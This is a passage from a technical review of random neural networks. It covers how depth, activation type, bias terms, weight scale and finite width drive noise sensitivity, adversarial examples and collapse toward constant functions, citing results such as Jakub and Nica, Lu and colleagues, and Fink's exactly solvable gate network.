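- If the depth goes to infinity, the network is quenched noise sensitive for any readout. It is also annealed noise sensitive if the readout is odd, meaning that reversing all its inputs reverses its output, or if the depth grows more slowly than exponentially in n.
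- If the readout is odd and the network is deep enough, then for a fixed string and any distance k from 1 to n − 1, about half of all strings at distance k have the other output, with probability tending to 1.

For k = 1, the last result means that about half of all single-bit flips change the output, so the average sensitivity is near n/2, as it is for a uniformly random truth table. If the noise rate ε shrinks with n, the number of layers only has to grow faster than log(1/ε) for the network to be noise sensitive.

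If a fraction v of the units in one sign layer disagree between two inputs, each unit in the next layer disagrees with probability (2/π) arctan √(v/(1 − v)). This is the θ/π formula with cos θ = 1 − 2v. For small v the probability is about (2/π)√v, which is much larger than v, and the disagreement grows with each layer toward one half. With 784 inputs, flipping one bit changes the output 2.3% of the time without hidden layers, 9.6% with one wide sign layer, 20% with two and 30% with three.

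Like the step units in the last section, sign units jump at zero and so magnify tiny differences, which ReLU units do not. The table shows the result for long strings in which each bit flips with probability 0.1, computed in the infinite-width limit, with a Gaussian weighted sum as the readout:

| Hidden layers L | ReLU: chance of a different output | Sign: chance of a different output |
|---|---|---|
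| 0 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.148 | 0.465 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.496 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.500 |

In this limit, ReLU networks without bias terms are noise stable even as their depth grows without bound. No layer can increase the angle between two inputs, so the output is no more likely to change than a perceptron's, which changes with probability about (2/π)√ε for small ε.

Jonasson and colleagues also study correlated weights, as a simple, tractable model of the dependence that training might create, not as a description of trained weights. Within each layer, the weights that connect one input to the different units share a correlation r. Deep sign networks remain noise sensitive if r approaches 1 slowly enough as n grows, but become noise stable if it approaches 1 faster, with 1 − r below about log log n/(18 log n). Strongly correlated units mostly give the same output,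 so a layer acts more like a single threshold.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons, are a more recent test of how sensitivity depends on the type of unit. A spiking neuron adds up its weighted inputs over several time steps and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. The total then drops by the threshold. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) bounds the noise sensitivity of wide random networks of these neurons, in a version whose outputs are −1 and 1. The network's answer is the class whose output neuron fires most often.

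They found that these networks are stable on average, in that randomly changing up to about √n of the n input bits leaves the output the same with high probability. However, their upper bound on noise sensitivity weakens quickly with depth because it contains the noise rate raised to the power 1/2^(2L+1), where L now counts all layers including the output layer. With five layers the exponent is 1/2048, so a noise rate of 0.01 contributes a factor of about 0.998. The bound also has a factor of (log n)^(3/2), so it is uninformative for networks of practical size at that depth.

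In simulations of five-layer networks with n = 100, 1,000 and 10,000, ten time steps and a noise rate of 1/√n, depth affected sensitivity more than the number of time steps did, but less than the bound suggests. The paper leaves open whether the bound's dependence on depth is real or comes from the proof. The method tracks disagreeing units from layer to layer, as for sign networks, and the units have the same kind of jump at their threshold. A rise in sensitivity with depth is therefore plausible here, but it is not evidence about ReLU networks.

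Araya and colleagues also compare their result with the distance to the nearest string with a different output. They restate this distance as being of order √n/log n, but the original theorem gives a lower bound of order √(n/log n), with the logarithm inside the square root.

### Adversarial examples in random ReLU networks

Random ReLU networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in order to change the output. This seems to contradict the claim that the networks are insensitive. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) covers networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before it. It proves that, from any nonzero input x with d coordinates, following the gradient along a path of length about ‖x‖/√d (up to logarithmic factors) almost always flips the sign of the output. In this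 report's notation, x has n coordinates and length √n, so the path length stays roughly constant as the length of x grows.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the condition that the layers shrink. Its theorem covers networks of constant depth in which no layer is too narrow relative to the widest one, so the widths may be polynomially related. Later papers extended this line of work to other activation functions (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022) and to convolutional networks (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

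Bartlett and colleagues explain this by noting that these networks are almost linear near a typical input. For a linear function ⟨w, x⟩ with a random w, the shortest way to change the sign is to move x straight toward the boundary, a distance of |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖. With weights of variance 1/n and an input of length √n, this distance is about 0.8 on average. For n = 784 and coordinates of −1 or 1, that means changing each coordinate by about 0.03. A bit flip instead changes one coordinate by 2. The label of a random perceptron can therefore change within a Euclidean distance of 0.8, while changing it with bit flips takes about four well-chosen flips or hundreds of random ones.

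The theorems on adversarial examples are compatible with low average sensitivity. Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity measure how often the output changes when input perturbations are chosen independently of the weights. An adversarial perturbation is chosen using the weights, and in high dimensions one direction can be very effective at changing the output even though almost all others are not. Low average sensitivity therefore does not guarantee robustness against an adversary.

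In 2020 Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks, with depths from 2 to 8 and 100 units per hidden layer. The networks were trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent on the input changed the network's label within a distance of a few units.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that when depth grows polynomially with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes an essentially constant function. Such a network also has no adversarial examples, because no nearby input flips the sign of its output. They did not determine how sensitivity falls between constant and polynomial depth, or what happens in extremely wide networks.

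In the infinite-width limit, the correlation map gives a rough estimate of the depth at which the change occurs. Without bias terms, the map has slope 1 at ρ = 1, so the typical size of the gradient relative to the output does not change with depth. A first-order calculation therefore puts the adversarial distance at about 0.8 for every L, but this calculation works only if the gradient stays nearly the same over that distance. In directions perpendicular to both inputs, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is the product of the slopes 1 − θ/π over the layers. Two inputs 0.8 apart start at an angle of 0.8/√n, so after L layers this correlation is about 1 − L/(3.9√n) when L is much smaller than √n. The network therefore stops being close to linear over the relevant distance at a depth of order √n, the same order at which extra layers start to reduce the effect of a single flipped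 bit.

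## What bias terms and weight scale change

Without bias terms, rescaling the weights leaves the truth table unchanged, so σ_w has no effect on the prior over functions. Bias terms break this symmetry because they don't scale with the weights, but the weights can still be rescaled if the bias terms are rescaled too. The gain g = σ_w²/2 is the factor by which a ReLU layer multiplies the mean squared size of its signal, and each weight equals √g times a weight drawn with σ_w² = 2. Positive factors pass through a ReLU, so the truth table stays the same if √g is removed from the weights of every layer and the bias terms in the l-th layer are divided by g^(l/2). The result is a network with gain 1 whose bias terms have standard deviation σ_b g^(−l/2) in the l-th layer. These bias terms grow exponentially with depth if g is below 1. If g is above 1, they shrink exponentially, and only those in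 the first few layers matter.

### Signal size and correlation

In the infinite-width limit, let q be the variance of a unit's value before the ReLU, for a given input, and let R(ρ) be the correlation map for networks without bias terms. Mingard and colleagues give the recursions with bias terms. From one layer to the next, the variance changes by

q → σ_b² + g q

and the covariance between the values for two inputs, with variances q and q′, becomes

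σ_b² + g √(qq′) R(ρ)

If the two inputs have the same signal size q, dividing the second expression by the first gives

1 − ρ_new = (1 − λ)(1 − R(ρ)), where λ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + g q)

Here λ is the share of the new variance that comes from the bias terms. A unit adds the same bias to its sum for every input, so the bias contribution is perfectly correlated between the two inputs. A layer with bias terms first narrows the gap 1 − ρ as before and then multiplies it by 1 − λ. How λ changes with depth depends on the gain.

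When the gain g is below 1, the signal size settles at σ_b²/(1 − g), where λ = 1 − g. Near ρ = 1, each layer therefore multiplies the gap by about g and the angle by about √g. The collapse is exponential, at a rate that doesn't depend on σ_b. A small σ_b only delays it. With σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0.01, an input signal of size 1 takes about 12 layers to shrink to the level the bias terms maintain.

Hayou and colleagues state that, for all σ_w below √2, the signal size has the same limit and the correlations converge exponentially. The exponential rate requires σ_b > 0, since without bias terms the correlations follow the slow power law at any weight scale.

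**Gain equal to 1.** The signal size grows by σ_b² per layer, so λ is about 1/L at depth L. For small angles the map becomes

θ_new ≈ θ (1 − 1/(2L) − θ/(3π))

Substituting θ = c/L gives c = 3π/2. The angle is then about 3π/(2L), and the chance of different outputs is about 3/(2L), half the value without bias terms. These approximations hold only when L is much larger than the starting signal size divided by σ_b². With a signal size of 2 and σ_b = 0.1, L must be much larger than 200 layers.

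When the gain is above 1, the signal grows exponentially with depth and λ shrinks exponentially. Bias terms raise the correlation in the first few layers and then stop mattering, so the angle returns to 3π/L.

The table gives the probability that the two outputs differ, computed by iterating the recursions from ρ = 0 and a signal size of 2. The last three columns use σ_b = 1.

| Hidden layers L | No bias terms | Gain 1/2 (σ_w = 1) | Gain 1 (σ_w² = 2) | Gain 2 (σ_w = 2) |
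|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.053 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.15 |

With bias terms and gain 1/2, ten layers bring the chance below 1%, compared with about 290 layers without bias terms. At gain 1 and L = 100, the chance is about 0.013 with bias terms and 0.027 without them.

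The gain-1/2 column applies to pairs of opposite strings in {−1, 1}^n. With σ_w = σ_b = 1, every string has signal size 2 before the first ReLU, and two opposite strings have covariance 1 − 1 = 0. No other pair starts further apart, so after ten layers any two strings get different outputs in at most 0.9% of networks. By the argument used earlier for 100 layers, at least 90% of these networks give more than 95% of their inputs the same output. Without bias terms, that argument guaranteed this for only 72% of networks, and it needed 100 layers. The average sensitivity for n = 7 falls from 1.21 with no hidden layers to 0.18 after five and 0.03 after ten. Without bias terms, it is still 0.90 after ten.

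In 2019 Hayou and colleagues plotted the outputs of random ReLU networks with 20 layers on the square [0, 1]². The outputs were almost constant with bias terms and a gain below 1, but varied much more with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 0. He and colleagues had recommended the second setting for ReLU networks in 2015 to keep the signal size constant from layer to layer.

### Sampling with bias terms

In 2019, Mingard and colleagues also sampled networks with bias terms, starting with a seven-input perceptron whose weights had variance 1 and whose bias b had standard deviation σ_b. As σ_b grows, the probabilities that T = 0 and that T = 2^n each rise toward 1/2, because a large b determines the output regardless of the input.

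At very small σ_b, however, the probability of T = 0 drops to half its value without a bias term. A tiny b can change the output only where the weighted sum is almost zero, which for almost all weights means only at the all-zero string. The output there is always 0 without a bias term, but is now 0 or 1 with equal probability, so T is equally likely to stay the same or rise by 1. T = 0 and T = 2^n then each have probability 2^(−(n+1)), and every value in between still has 2^(−n). The total probability of the two constant functions stays at 1/128 for n = 7, but is now split equally between them instead of belonging entirely to the constant-0 function.

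The perceptron outputs 0 on every input exactly when −b is at least the sum of its positive weights. With n = 7, the computed probability of this is about 5% at σ_b = 1 and 39% at σ_b = 10. Including the case where it outputs 1 on every input, the perceptron is constant about 10% of the time at σ_b = 1 and 78% at σ_b = 10.

The deeper networks in the same paper had seven inputs, hidden layers of 64 units and σ_w = 1. The probability of T = 0 approached 1/2 as the number of layers grew, and also as σ_b grew. Collapse is exponential at a gain of 1/2 with bias terms, so the effect is faster in these samples than it would be in networks with a gain of 1 or more. Without bias terms, a perceptron with inputs in {−1, 1}^7 always gives T = 64, and adding them restored the preference for unbalanced functions. The same preference appeared in four-layer convolutional networks (which apply the same small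 set of weights at every position of an image), evaluated on 100 images from MNIST or from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

According to the paper, the theorem that an extra ReLU layer lowers the average class-balance entropy also holds for networks with bias terms when σ_b > 1. For smaller σ_b, it holds only from some depth onward. For input strings in {−1, 1}^n, it holds at every layer for any σ_b, because these strings all have the same signal size, so the correlation of every pair rises with each layer and the average entropy falls.

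When inputs have different lengths, σ_b > 1 does not guarantee that their correlation rises with depth. Take σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 2 and two inputs that point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other, such as an image and a brighter copy. If the weights contribute 400 and 1,600 to their signal sizes in the first layer, the correlation falls from 0.99876 with no hidden layers to 0.99757 with one, and the chance of different outputs rises from 1.6% to 2.2%. The correlation falls because a bias term adds the same amount to both signals in a new direction, which turns the shorter signal more than the longer one. The condition σ_b > 1 probably came from the denominator in the proof's formula for the ratio of successive correlations, which does not follow from the recursion. The theorem's conclusion still holds for the bit strings in {−1, 1}^n that the paper samples, and the proof for networks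 without bias terms is unaffected.

### Why large weights do not separate inputs in a ReLU network

With some other activations, large weights have the opposite effect and push inputs apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked this out for general activations φ and illustrated it with tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Suppose the signal size has settled at a fixed value q*. The slope of the correlation map at ρ = 1 is then

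χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²], with z a standard Gaussian

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered if χ₁ is below 1, where nearby inputs converge, and chaotic if χ₁ is above 1, where even a tiny difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer.

The formula compares how much a layer stretches the difference between two nearby signals, through its weights and the slope of φ, with how much it changes the size of the signals themselves. Tanh outputs never exceed 1 in size, so the squared signal size can't exceed σ_w² + σ_b², and large weights can stretch differences without enlarging the signals in proportion. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1 and no upper limit. A ReLU layer on average multiplies the squared size of both a small difference and the signals by g, and then the bias terms add σ_b² to the squared signal size but nothing to the difference. The relative difference can therefore only stay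 the same or shrink, whatever σ_w is.

Large weights do not make a ReLU network chaotic, because the slope of its correlation map for inputs of equal size is 1 − λ, which never exceeds 1. The formula for χ₁ gives σ_w²/2, which is above 1 when σ_w² > 2, but it does not apply there because the signal size has no fixed value q* when the gain is above 1.

For tanh at fixed σ_b > 0, Poole and colleagues found that the correlation always converges to 1 when σ_w is small. As σ_w rises past the point where χ₁ = 1, the limit falls below 1, and for very large σ_w it approaches 0. In their 2016 simulations with 1,000 units per layer and σ_b = 0.3, signal sizes settled within about 4 layers and correlations took about 20. They also sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. In the chaotic phase, its image became more tangled with each layer, and its total curvature grew exponentially with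 depth.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, studied the same contrast for Boolean functions. Every real-valued function on {−1, 1}^n is a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each subset of the input bits. The degree of a parity function is the size of its subset, so the degree-0 component is a constant. In an infinitely wide random network, the coefficients in this sum are independent Gaussians whose variances depend only on the degree. Yang and Salman proved a weak form of simplicity bias for all activations, in which the variance cannot rise as the function becomes more complex.

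The constant component's share of the total variance equals the average correlation between the final values of two random strings. For long strings, the correlation map gives a share of about 0.74 after five ReLU layers without bias terms, and about 0.99 with σ_w = σ_b = 1.

For networks with erf units (an S-shaped activation close to tanh), Yang and Salman found that larger weights and more layers can make the simplicity bias arbitrarily weak. In the extreme case, the random function resembles white noise. Yang and Salman's example used σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0, according to Mingard and colleagues. With these values and n = 7, the recursion for erf gives an average sensitivity of about 3.1 after five hidden layers and 3.4 after ten, close to the 3.5 of a uniformly drawn truth table.

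Mingard and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019 with tanh networks on seven-bit strings. With σ_b = 0 and weights in the chaotic regime, the bias toward particular functions weakened as they added layers. With σ_b = 10, in the ordered regime, the constant functions became more probable. Even in the chaotic case, the prior does not become completely uniform, because a tanh network without bias terms gives opposite inputs opposite final values. Half of the truth table therefore determines the other half, and in the limit of many layers, all functions with this property are equally likely. For n = 7, they make up 2^64 of the 2^128 possible functions.

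*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that people do not typically train networks with such settings, but that the settings do show where simplicity bias breaks down. Bias terms also counteract chaos in networks with sign units. Without them, two different strings that are not opposites become uncorrelated with depth, which leads to a uniform distribution over truth tables. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) plots the correlation map for sign units with bias terms, and the limiting correlation rises as the bias terms grow. At σ_w = σ_b = 1, the map matches the one for step units, which has a limiting correlation of about 0.79.

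Smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as the widely used GELU and SiLU, lie between these cases. They look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, the fixed signal size on GELU's edge of chaos is unstable when it is below about 3.6. A deep network then drifts toward larger signals, where the rounding is negligible and the unit acts as a ReLU.

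### Measured complexity across activations

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how depth, weight size and activation affect the complexity of random networks with real-valued inputs and outputs. They drew weights and bias terms from uniform distributions and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid over the square [−1, 1]². One complexity score is the average frequency in the Fourier decomposition of the resulting image. Other scores use polynomials or the compressed length of the output, and the scores agreed closely.

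The networks had one to six layers. For ReLU, the weights ranged from the usual starting size to ten times that. Nearly all ReLU networks had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. For tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. For GELU and similar activations, it rose slightly but stayed close to ReLU's. Width had no effect.

Two changes to the architecture lowered the complexity of networks with other activations. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to mean 0 and variance 1, made complexity almost independent of weight size. Residual connections brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels at every depth. Gating, in which a layer multiplies two signals together, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

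The result for ReLU weight size agrees with the gain calculation. Between layers of equal width, the usual initial weight size corresponds to σ_w = 1, so doubling the weights gives a gain of 2. Over almost all of the tested range, the signal outgrows the bias terms, and the weight scale has little effect on the function.

Teney and colleagues' finding that depth does not change ReLU complexity is compatible with the collapse toward constant functions, because their complexity scores are mostly insensitive to this collapse. The compression score divides each network's own output range into ten levels. An output that varies by 1% around a large constant therefore gets the same score as one with the same pattern centred on zero, although thresholding at zero makes the first constant and the second balanced. The Fourier score in the main paper leaves out the constant component. This insensitivity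 probably also explains why they list the size of the bias terms as having no impact on complexity, whereas it had a large impact in the Boolean samples.

They also tested transformers by sampling 100-token sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2 and measuring how well the sequences compressed. The standard model produced fairly simple sequences. Switching its activation function to ReLU made them simpler, and switching to tanh or sine made them more complex. Making the signals larger by changing the scale in layer normalization also raised complexity.

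The *Neural Redshift* supplement describes an experiment in which small networks were trained to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels. The weights within each layer were then shuffled, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks returned to low complexity, while the tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept part of the complexity they had gained in training. Because ReLU networks are scale-invariant, the size of their weights can't store that complexity, so it must be in how the weights are arranged.

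Activation and weight size control how complex a random network is, so one can choose them to suit a task. Teney and colleagues tested networks on labels based on modular arithmetic, which change often as the input changes. ReLU networks generalised only on the easiest of three versions of the task. Some networks with other activations solved all three after a multiplier in front of the activation was tuned.

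Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function in an outer training loop, as a curve through about 50 adjustable points, while an inner loop trained the network. On image classification, the learned curves brought almost no gain over ReLU. Curves that started as ReLU ended up close to GELU. On regression tasks and on 16 tabular datasets, the learned activations did better than ReLU and often produced more complex functions. The gain varied between the tabular datasets, and on some, low complexity was best and ReLU performed quite well.

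## How finite width speeds up the collapse

Most of the rates so far come from the infinite-width limit, in which the average over a layer's units equals its expected value. In a layer of N units, the average differs from that value by a random amount with variance of order 1/N. One such error has little effect, but each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so the errors compound, and their combined variance after L layers is of order L/N. The limit is accurate when L is much smaller than N, but not when the two are comparable.

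### What one layer does to a small angle

Jakub and Nica study networks with σ_w² = 2 and no bias terms. They follow ln sin²θ instead of θ, because the random errors multiply the angle rather than add to it. They prove that for a small angle θ and a large width N, one layer lowers ln sin²θ on average by about

2θ/(3π) + 2/N

and that the change has variance of about 8/N. The first term is the infinite-width shrinkage. The second does not depend on the angle, so it keeps working when the first has almost vanished.

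Both width terms follow from a short calculation. Suppose M of the N units are on, which is usually about half. For nearly parallel inputs, the same units are on for both. On these units, the first input's values have the squared length of M independent Gaussians. The second input's values differ from them by θ times fresh independent Gaussians, and only the part of this difference at right angles to the first signal changes the direction. That part has M − 1 dimensions left, so

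sin²θ_new ≈ θ² × (sum of M − 1 squared Gaussians) / (sum of M squared Gaussians)

The logarithm of a sum of k squared Gaussians has a mean of about ln k − 1/k and a variance of about 2/k. The logarithm of the ratio therefore has a mean of about −1/M and a variance of about 4/M, or −2/N and 8/N when M = N/2.

### From a power law to an exponential

The two terms are equal when θ = 3π/N. Since the infinite-width angle is about 3π/L, a pair of inputs reaches this angle at a depth of about N. Beyond that depth, the typical angle falls like exp(−L/N) instead of like 1/L.

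If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N. A single layer of 10 units therefore shrinks the typical angle by the same width factor as 100 layers of 1,000 units. In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin (2018) proved that the variance of the squared derivatives of a random ReLU network's outputs with respect to its inputs grows exponentially with this same sum.

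In 2023 Jakub and Nica tested their formulas on 5,000 random networks of width 256, giving each two inputs separated by an angle of 0.1 radians. Their formula for the mean matched the simulations better than the infinite-width rule did. They also predicted the distribution of ln sin²θ by treating each layer's change as Gaussian. Using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, they found no significant difference between the predicted and simulated distributions after one layer (p = 0.987) or after 30 (p = 0.186).

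After 30 layers, the shift in the mean is small compared with the spread. Iterating the rule gives a typical angle of 0.068, against 0.076 at infinite width. But the standard deviation of ln sin²θ is about 0.85, so roughly two thirds of the networks have an angle between 0.045 and 0.105. In some networks, the inputs end up further apart than they started, which can't happen at infinite width.

For greater depths, it helps to solve the rule. The typical angle after L layers is given approximately by

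1/θ_L ≈ e^(L/N)/θ₀ + (N/(3π)) (e^(L/N) − 1)

which turns into the earlier 1/θ₀ + L/(3π) as N grows. The table applies it to a starting angle of 0.1 and 100 layers. The last column comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

| Width N | Angle from the rule | Chance of different outputs at that angle | Chance averaged over all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.048 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
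| 1,024 | 0.045 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 0.014 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The infinite-width calculation is still accurate at width 1,024, but at width 64 it is off by a factor of more than three. The table uses 2/N for the width term, which is 0.031 per layer at N = 64. Jakub and Nica's full expression gives 0.053, but the excess is of order 1/N², beyond the stated accuracy of their theorem. The calculation with M active units gives 0.033, so their full expression would overstate the collapse at this width.

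### The typical network and the average network

The last two columns differ because the average chance of different outputs depends on the average of θ_L, not on the average of its logarithm. Given the hidden layers, this chance is exactly θ_L/π at any width, because the final weights are Gaussian and independent of those layers.

For small angles, finite width leaves the average angle unchanged. In the ratio above, the average square root of the upper sum times the average inverse square root of the lower sum is exactly 1 for any M of at least 2. In a typical network, the angle shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/N) per layer, but a minority of networks have larger angles that offset this in the average. The average over networks falls faster than at infinite width only because the infinite-width shrinkage acts more strongly on large angles, and random errors produce more of those.

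Treating the layers as continuous time gives the average in the table and the long-run rate. At depths far beyond N, the average chance falls roughly like exp(−L/(4N)), a quarter of the typical rate. The average sensitivities calculated earlier are therefore more accurate at finite width than the typical angle suggests. At width 64 and depth 100, most networks are less sensitive than the average, and a few are much more sensitive.

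### Layers that switch off

A ReLU layer outputs only zeros for an input if none of its N units receives a positive value. Each unit is off with probability 1/2, independently of the others given the layer before, so this happens with probability 2^(−N) per layer. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, proved that a given nonzero input survives L layers with probability exactly

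(1 − 2^(−N))^L

for any independent weights with a distribution symmetric around zero.

Without bias terms, an input that dies in some layer has a final value of exactly zero, which the threshold maps to output 0. An input that survives gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. A given input therefore has output 0 with probability 1 − ½(1 − 2^(−N))^L, which is more than 1/2. At a depth of 100, this is 55% for width 10 and 98% for width 5. In the infinite-width limit, the constant functions 0 and 1 are equally likely (apart from the all-zero string, which always gets 0), but at fixed width the probability of the constant 0 function approaches 1 as depth grows. *Fractional moment-preserving initialization schemes for training deep neural networks* (2020) proves that the signal in a ReLU network without bias terms goes to zero almost surely with depth, whatever the weight scale σ_w is.

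Bias terms make the two constants equally likely again. After a dead layer, the next layer receives only its own biases, so all inputs that died there have identical signals from then on, and their shared final value is as likely to be positive as negative. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) describes the simplest case, in which the last hidden layer is dead and the output equals the last bias.

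A network is constant if every input dies. In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) call a network "born dead" if it computes a constant function before training. They proved that the probability of being born dead goes to 1 as depth grows at fixed width and to 0 as width grows at fixed depth. With L hidden layers of width N, it is at most 1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L, the chance that a given input dies.

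They also estimated the probability from a million random networks per setting, with one real-valued input and no bias terms. With nine hidden layers, it was below 1% at width 10, above 10% at width 5 and about 60% at width 3. The bound gives 0.9%, 25% and 70% for the same widths. The true probability is lower because the network computes a straight line on each side of zero, so the signals from both x = 1 and x = −1 have to die.

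Rister and Rubin argue, partly under an assumption about the variance of the output, that as depth and width grow together, the chance of a whole network surviving approaches the chance of a single input surviving. This fits the shrinking angle between signals, since inputs with nearly parallel signals mostly die in the same layer.

A small width is enough to avoid dead layers. By the bound of Lu and colleagues, a width of log₂(L/δ) keeps the probability that a network of depth L is born dead below δ. For δ = 1%, 14 units per layer are enough for 100 layers and 24 for 100,000. At width N, dead layers matter at depths of order 2^N, whereas the angle between two inputs starts to collapse exponentially at a depth of about N. With 64 units per layer, dead layers are practically irrelevant at any depth anyone would build.

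Both groups proposed changes to the random weights for narrow networks. Lu and colleagues draw one randomly chosen weight or bias of each unit from a distribution on the positive numbers, which lowers the bound but doesn't prevent collapse at extreme depth. Rister and Rubin flip the signs of weights according to the training data, which guarantees that at least a fraction 2^(−L) of the data points survive L layers.

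### Outputs that shrink while their variance stays the same

Finite width also changes the size of the final value. With σ_w² = 2 and no bias terms, its variance over random draws of the weights is the same at every depth, but as depth grows, more of that variance comes from a few networks with very large outputs. *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks* (Grzejdziak, 2023) gives the extreme case of one unit per layer, where the output is nonzero with probability 2^(−L), so all of the variance comes from the rare networks with nonzero output.

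Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, measures how much rare large values contribute. It is 3 for a Gaussian. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, derived an exact recursion for it and proved that it grows without bound if the widths stay between 2 and some fixed maximum. For a fixed input and Gaussian weights, the recursion reduces to multiplication by 1 + 5/N at each ReLU layer, so the kurtosis of the final value is

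3 (1 + 5/N)^L

After 100 layers, this is 4.9 at width 1,024 and about 5,500 at width 64.

The typical signal size in a network of finite width N shrinks to zero as depth grows. Each layer changes the logarithm of the squared signal size by a random amount with a mean of about −5/(2N) and a variance of about 5/N. After 100 layers, the typical squared signal is about 78% of its theoretical mean at width 1,024 and about 2% at width 64. The paper instead infers from the growing kurtosis that the variance in a finite sample of outputs vanishes. Kurtosis alone can't establish this, because a distribution can have infinite kurtosis and still have typical values of ordinary size.

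The paper's formula for the sample variance also assumes independent outputs, but one network's outputs on a dataset share the same weights. These outputs are close together partly because the inputs' representations have merged, which would happen even if kurtosis didn't grow. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (Luther and Seung, 2019) distinguishes the total variance, over weights and inputs, from the variance over inputs for a fixed network, and shows that the gap between them grows with depth.

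Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues measured the combined effect in random networks with 100 layers of 10 units. The results first appeared in the 2023 thesis. They drew 10,000 networks for most initialization schemes and ran each network on the whole CIFAR10 training set. With four of the five random schemes, including the standard choice σ_w² = 2, the variance over images was below 0.001 in 90% of networks after 80 layers. With the fifth, MetaInit, the variance exploded. A deterministic scheme that sets most layers to the identity kept the variance constant after the first layer.

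Signal shrinkage affects the truth table only if the network has bias terms, because it raises their share λ. At gain 1, λ falls like 1/L in the infinite-width limit. At finite width, random shrinkage keeps the typical signal size from growing beyond the order of Nσ_b². The typical λ then stays of order 1/N, which adds to the exponential collapse beyond a depth of about N.

### An exactly solvable network of random gates

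Dead layers make inputs merge completely, but at ordinary widths this happens too rarely to study. In *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, Fink solved a model in which complete merging is the only mechanism of collapse. The network has k input bits and k nodes in each hidden layer. Every node, including the single output node, applies a uniformly random Boolean function to all k nodes below it. With one level of nodes, the network is a uniformly drawn truth table.

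Adding a level at the bottom sends each of the 2^k input strings to an independent, uniformly random string of k bits, and the rest of the network then processes that string. If the rest of the network maps i of the 2^k strings to 1, each input gets output 1 with probability i/2^k. Writing m = 2^k, the number T of inputs that the deeper network maps to 1 therefore follows a binomial distribution:

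P(T_new = j given T = i) = C(m, j) (i/m)^j (1 − i/m)^(m−j)

where C(m, j) is the binomial coefficient. These probabilities form the transition matrix. Population geneticists use the same process, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how a gene variant spreads or dies out by chance.

The states T = 0 and T = m are absorbing. If the rest of the network is constant, another level at the bottom can't make it vary. For k = 2, one level gives T = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The chance of moving from each of these to T = 0 is 1, 81/256, 16/256, 1/256 and 0. The probability of the constant 0 function at depth 2 is therefore (256 + 324 + 96 + 4)/4096 = 680/4096, or 0.166. Fink's exact results continue as follows:

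| Depth | Each constant function | Each function with one 1 (such as AND) | Each function with two 1s (such as XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

Complete enumeration of the k = 2 networks up to depth 5 matched the theory exactly. Samples of two million networks for k = 3 and k = 4 matched it within statistical error.

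The eigenvalues of the transition matrix determine how fast the function collapses. Two of them are 1, one for each constant function, and the next is 1 − 1/2^k, so the probability that the function is not yet constant is eventually multiplied by 1 − 1/2^k at each level. The gap of 1/2^k between these eigenvalues is also the probability that one level maps two different strings to the same string.

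Before the constant functions dominate, the distribution of T over the other functions becomes nearly flat, like that of a perceptron without a bias term. This flattening happens about twice as fast as the constants come to dominate. Fink puts the crossover at a depth of order 2^k, after which the output is essentially one of the two constants, chosen with equal probability.

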